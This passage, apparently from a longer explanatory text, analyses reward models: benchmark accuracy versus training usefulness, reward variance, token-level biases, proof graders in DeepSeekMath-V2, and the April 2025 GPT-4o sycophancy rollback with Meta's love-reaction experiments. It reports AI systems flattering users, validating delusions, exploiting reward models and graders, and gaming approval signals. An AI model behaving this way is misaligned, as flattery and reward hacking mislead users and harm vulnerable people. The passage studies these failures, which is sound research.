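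The ties group contains requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose it scores red 3.0, green 2.5 and brown 2.2. The order is correct, but the gap between red and green (0.5) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.3). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

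The labels are most reliable where a program or a person could check the answer. In the factuality group, the researchers discarded about 30% of the items because the two language models disagreed. If both models made the same mistake, the item stayed in the benchmark, and any model that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The change from one wrong answer per question to three could explain much of the drop. If a model ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks the right answer first 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The comparisons all use the right answer's score, so they aren't independent, and the effect is probably smaller.

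The table gives some of the leading results in the paper. The LMUnit, Gemini and Claude models are language models acting as judges.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (72 billion) | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
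| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

Skywork's 66.3% on precise instructions comes from only 160 prompts, so its 95% confidence interval is about seven points either way. The overall score, a plain average of the six groups, has a standard error of roughly one point. The two-point lead over LMUnit is therefore weak evidence that Skywork is better, even on prompts like these.

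Researchers were still using the benchmark in mid-2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges that receive written guidance. It leaves out the ties group and sets aside 100 items from each other group for developing the guidance. This guards against testing on the training data but leaves only 60 test items about precise instructions.

### From benchmark scores to better answers

Developers want a benchmark to predict how useful a reward model will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-n selection. They had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models then chose the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results in this experiment, so a straight line would explain about three quarters of the variation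 in those results.

The experiment made prediction relatively easy. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and the researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave too many correct answers. The correlation could be lower among good reward models choosing between a strong model's answers.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests, which was 54.1 before training. The table shows seven of the 17. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores should only be compared within each column.

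| Reward model built from | Trained on | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork data | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
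| Tulu 8B SFT | reversed Tulu data | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | reversed Tulu data | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. It was built from a Llama model that came from the same base model as Tulu but was trained differently afterward. Nine other reward models were built from Tulu and trained on data that matched the policy's prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark did identify the reward models that the researchers had made bad by reversing the preferences in the training data.

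Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one. They used each policy's best score during training, so the results exclude any later decline from overoptimisation.

### How an accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the effect of these differences using reward variance, the average squared difference between a reply's score and the average score of the policy's replies. Reward variance is low when the reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

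Suppose a policy has three likely replies to a question, each with a probability of one third, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the three replies and gibberish from 0 to 1.

| | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Muddled explanation | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Wrong explanation | 0 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0 | 0 |
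| Pairs ranked correctly | – | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | – | 0.00007 | 0.107 |

In a simple form of training without a KL penalty, each step multiplies a reply's probability p by

e^(p × (score − average score))

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The policy's average true quality starts at 0.500. After one step it is 0.501 with model A and 0.524 with model B. Model B ranks a wrong explanation above a muddled one, but it teaches about 20 times faster because it gives the clear explanation a much higher score than the other two. Model A uses almost its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, which does not help a policy that never writes gibberish.

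Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. If the program generates two replies and keeps the one with the higher score, the average quality is 0.72 with model A and 0.61 with model B. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. This may help explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n results much better than it predicted reinforcement learning results.

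For reinforcement learning, they proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof covers policies that write one token at a time, as language models do, but it assumes exact gradients, while real training uses estimates. Two further proofs, for a simpler policy with a separate adjustable number for each reply, show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for training one policy can be a poor choice for another.

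The researchers then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM to stand in for true quality. They compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave them a perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. True quality rose much more slowly with the compressed scores. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary models even worked better than training on ArmoRM itself.

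That advantage was temporary, because with longer training on an inaccurate reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy, but at 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the comparison involved only a few reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow.

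In another experiment, they trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance, and training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but without a matching improvement in true quality. A developer therefore needs to measure a reward model's accuracy and variance on answers from the policy they plan to train. Public benchmarks don't provide these measurements because their answers come from other models.

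### Scoring every one-token reply

A benchmark cannot rule out that a reward model gives an absurdly high score to some answer outside the sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty for one-token replies by scoring every possible one with ten reward models. They took the idea from a programmer who had tested mathematical functions on all four billion values of a common number format.

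The search was feasible because reward models built on Gemma, Google's open models, have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. At 1,000 replies a second, scoring all 256,000 one-token replies takes just over four minutes. Scoring every two-token reply would take about two years, and scoring every three-token reply would take over 500,000 years.

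Nine of the ten models came from the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best two-billion-parameter model. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers also asked for the best thing and the worst thing. Each reward model scored every token as a reply, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

Reward models trained for the same purpose ranked words in noticeably different orders. A Gemma-based model with two billion parameters gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and other forms of "love", along with "felicity", followed by "sonder", the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments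 of code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words had appeared mainly in rejected answers during training.

To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users of a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. They had the reward models score the same items, many of which are longer than one token. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between reward models, which means roughly 78% of pairs were in the same order, and 0.29 between the models and the people, or roughly 65% of pairs.

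Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM, the stand-in for true quality in the experiments on reward variance, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among people and 6,591st on average among the models. The website's users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could express personal tastes. The models are therefore not necessarily wrong wherever they disagree with people, but the size of the difference for "Black people" is still hard to excuse.

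In the complete scores, most models separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative words when the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing. When it asked for the worst thing, half of them separated negative words more sharply. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between harmful answers. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After allowing for how positive each word was, this held for eight of the ten models on the "worst" prompt but only two on the "best" prompt.

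### What a complete search leaves open

For each prompt and model, the search found the highest-scoring one-token reply with certainty. It did not show whether the score was correct, because there is no equivalent of an endgame table to settle whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". The search covered every one-token reply, but for only three prompts, a tiny sample of the questions a person might ask.

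Christian and colleagues also searched longer replies, using a method that starts from a string of tokens and uses the reward model's gradient to decide which token to replace next. With the two-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the best single token for the "greatest thing" prompt had scored 4.6, but this search found a three-token reply that scored 9.4. The complete search of single tokens therefore did not establish a maximum score for longer replies.

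This adversarial search gives only a lower bound on the highest score, just as KataGo's trained opponents gave a lower bound on its exploitability. Many of the replies the search found were ungrammatical, so a policy that stayed close to ordinary language might never write them. Some patterns from the one-token search reappeared, including very low scores for code and for some references to identity groups. The researchers did not test the effects of framing on longer replies.

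### Preferences inherited from the base model

In the follow-up study *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked why some models favoured "love" and others "freedom". They increased the number of prompts from three to 54, half positive and half negative, and used word lists that psychologists had developed. One list separates words about individual achievement, such as "success", from words about relationships, such as "friends".

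Among the same ten reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked achievement words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The differences were moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma-based models, and about four relationship words and two achievement words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts.

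The original language models showed the same difference before they were trained as reward models. To test whether it carried over, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with up to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

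Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from those built on the other two families after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two existing reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

An ensemble of reward models built from the same language model will therefore probably keep any preference the models inherited from it. The controlled runs used small models and measured one contrast between two kinds of word, so they don't show how much inherited preferences affect full-length answers.

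### Rewards that a program can check

When a problem has a known answer, a developer can avoid using a learned reward. A program compares the policy's final answer with the correct one, or runs its code against a set of tests, and gives a reward if it passes. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek describe this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* as the usual way to train models in mathematics, and cite the paper on R1, the reasoning model the company released in January 2025. The approach helped models improve from poor to near-perfect scores within a year in competitions that require only a final answer.

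Such a reward has no learned score whose errors a policy could exploit. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking notes that people often assume it is robust for this reason, but that the check covers very little of what the policy does. A model can guess the answer, make up its reasoning or misuse its tools, and still pass.

A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to valid and invalid reasoning if both reach the correct answer. For example, simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gives 1/4, which is correct, but the method is invalid. Such a program also cannot check a proof, because the statement to be proved is already known and only the argument is in question. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often produced invalid proofs and often accepted incorrect ones.

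### Graders for proofs, and graders for the graders

DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore uses a learned grader. Starting from 17,503 competition problems, the researchers generated proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, one with minor errors 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a language model to list a proof's faults and give it a score. The grader's own reward was

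1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|,

provided that it followed the required format.

This rewarded the right score even if the reasons were wrong. Suppose mathematicians gave a proof 0.5 because it skipped a case. A grader that overlooked the skipped case but reported a nonexistent error could also give 0.5 and receive full reward. Language models acting as graders have sometimes accepted answers that had no content.

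To address the invented faults, the researchers had mathematicians rate a set of the grader's reports and trained a second grader to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating of its report, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the second grader supplied these ratings, and the first had been trained to raise them, so some of the rise could come from reports that exploit the second grader's errors. New ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence of whether the reports improved.

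The researchers used the first grader as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess each proof itself, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-assessment.

| Proof's score from the grader | Score the policy gives itself | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
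| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, as long as the grader has noticed the fault.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new examples. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and used further checks to decide whether the faults it reported were real. If enough reports confirmed a fault, the proof received the lowest score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were dropped. This process completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, the scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

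Repeated grading works well against faults that the grader detects some of the time. If each run has an independent 20% chance of detecting a fault, the chance that 64 runs all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the grader never detects that kind of fault, 64 runs are no better than one. The process then labels the proof correct and trains the next grader on the wrong label. KataGo's self-play had a similar weakness with rings of stones.

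The best check on the whole system came from mathematicians who marked its highest-scoring proofs. The system completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from China's 2024 olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where it scored 118 out of 120. The best human score in the Putnam was 90. For each problem, the system had generated at least 64 proofs and improved the most promising ones for up to 16 rounds, so the mathematicians marked proofs selected by the grader's scores. Because of this selection, average accuracy on random proofs would have been much weaker evidence.

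All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 grading runs. Even if we treat these as 20 independent tests with no failures, up to about 15% of such proofs could still be wrong by the 3/n rule. The problems also came from competitions, and experts could recognise a correct proof, so the result may not carry over to research problems, where checking a proof can take specialists months.

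## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts can check a chatbot's proof, but when people ask for advice or encouragement, the easiest evidence to collect about the reply is whether they liked it. In April 2025, OpenAI added this kind of evidence to the reward for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

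### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better problem-solving and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but no change to the reward. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

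Users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

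By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, report that the company went back to a version from late March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

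### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves after training. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included fresher data and changed how ChatGPT uses its memory of earlier conversations.

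Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

To see how this can happen, suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.30 higher, and two new signals score the flattering reply higher by 0.20 and 0.15. The last column uses the earlier formula for ideal training with a KL penalty and an optimisation strength λ of 20.

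| Signals used | Candid score minus flattering score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | +0.30 | 0.2% |
| Primary and first new signal | +0.10 | 12% |
| Primary and second new signal | +0.15 | 5% |
| All three | −0.05 | 73% |

Most replies are still candid when either new signal is added alone, but most are flattering when both are added, even though the primary signal has not changed. A developer who tested the two additions separately could approve both and still get a sycophantic model. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

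Outsiders often gave a simpler explanation than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given too much influence to immediate thumbs-up signals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that teams at the company traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. In its own longer explanation, OpenAI was more cautious and named several changes that "may have played a part". The company did not publish the reward models, their weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside can say how much of the flattery that signal caused.

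### Four checks before release

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check that a new version goes through.

| Check | What it measures | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | generally good |
| Safety tests | mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | no separate result given |
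| Expert testers | how the model feels to talk to | some felt it was slightly off |
| Comparison test with users | thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations included tests of behaviour, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its release process.

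OpenAI could block a release based on its safety tests, but it used them mainly to check whether someone with bad intentions could get harmful help. The April model posed a different danger because it could harm well-meaning users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It reserved tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, for models that might be at the frontier.

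The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that the new version prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The two accounts may describe different parts of the testing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, claims that testers had been told to concentrate on tone and style, which OpenAI did not say.

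In the comparison test, or A/B test, a small share of users receive the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested several candidates this way. Users preferred the replies of the version OpenAI later released, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

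OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because some experts had misgivings they couldn't quantify. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Why the user test favoured the same mistake

If users tend to give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a reward based on those ratings will favour flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will favour the model trained on that reward. Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering replies and 50% of candid ones, although the candid ones are more useful. With 1,000 ratings of each kind, the measured difference is about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With 100,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong choice. TD-Gammon's rollouts of its own moves had a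 similar weakness, because the program's mistakes affected both the choice of move and the check on it.

The user test was still worth running because it could have caught a reward model that predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings badly, or a policy that had found replies the reward model scored highly but people did not like. But it could not reveal a preference that the test users shared with the users whose ratings had supplied the reward.

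Other measures of popularity have the same limit. Willison (2025) noted that the March version of GPT-4o had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Altman later called this version, among others, too sycophantic.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and some of them might press thumbs-up when the chatbot endorsed a delusion. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some of these cases occurred outside the few days of the April update, and we cannot tell from them what a different reward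 would have prevented.

The public complaints may have been more informative partly because people could read replies written for someone else. People have less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's café idea than praise for their own.

### Meta's experiments with user approval

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta published the results of a similar experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, called a love reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 received one, so they raised the share of such messages to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They then trained three chat models using this reward model and separate ones for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to the love-reaction reward.

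| Weight on love reward | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains in love reactions came from an A/B test with a million prompts for each model. The 28% gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%, so it was almost certainly not due to chance. The model with the largest gain also had the lowest helpfulness score, and sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation.

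Han and colleagues also checked their reward model against the results of ten earlier model versions. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions. This is strong evidence that it predicted approval, but it does not show that approval is a good measure of a reply's quality. A developer who looked only at love reactions would have released the model that kept saying goodbye. The fall in helpfulness is less certain than the gain in love reactions, because another learned reward model measured it.

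An A/B test is more useful when it measures something the reward does not. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' choices, while the A/B tests measured how much the public used the product. For version 12, the reward model rated the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal prompts the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, the share of users who engaged hardly changed, and those users engaged 2.9% less.

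The researchers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. They used predicted thumbs-ups only to select training examples, and left open whether to use such signals in reinforcement learning. Their A/B tests could show that a model was less engaging than the reward model had predicted, but not whether more engagement was good for users.

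### Testing reward models for agreement

OpenAI's reward models are private, but researchers can test public ones. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

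They then used best-of-n sampling to choose replies from an ordinary chat model. Choosing from more candidates made the selected reply agree with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. The reward model's preferences therefore carried over to the chat model's replies, although the researchers had measured them on replies from a different language model.

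Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. They did not test this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts.

The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as how often they choose agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. Overall, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But Bradley and Terry's formula uses log-odds, and the log-odds of choosing agreement average −0.09 here, so a reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score corrections slightly higher on average. A thumbs signal would not provide this protection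 if the users in danger did not recognise the danger.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. The method needs an automatic detector of such agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too. Shapira and colleagues have not yet measured how well the minimal penalty works in practice.

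### Promised changes and later measurements

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good;
- to add tests for sycophancy and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- to give more weight to expert testers;
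- to let some users try a version early and comment on it;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests and the stronger role for expert testers address the shared bias most directly because they do not depend on whether users liked the replies. Early trials would help less if the volunteers also enjoyed being flattered, although written comments can reveal more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

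In its first explanation, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether this helped would depend on how it measured satisfaction. Return visits would have been a poor guide in April, since HH did well on how often users came back daily. Han and colleagues found the same connection in Meta's data, where users who gave more hearts or thumbs-ups on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

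In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew another update, this one to the smaller model o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. According to its release notes, automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The notes for some later updates, including those to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March, describe improvements in tone but list no known limitations. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In August 2026 it clarified its guidance on how models should handle false premises, but the release notes contain no sycophancy scores.

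Independent tests have mostly examined finished chatbots. Shapira and colleagues cite several that compare a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer after the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's, and report that sycophancy persisted even in frontier systems in 2025. These tests measure agreement about facts, so a model could pass them and still praise a bad business idea. They also cannot identify the cause of flattery, which could be the model's reward, its other training or its system prompt. Tests of public reward models examine one of these possible causes more directly, but they do not show what OpenAI's reward models favoured.

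GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and two outside groups compared it with earlier models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found that it handled simulated mental health crises much better than earlier models did. Both groups tested the finished system, and neither measured flattery directly.

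Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.
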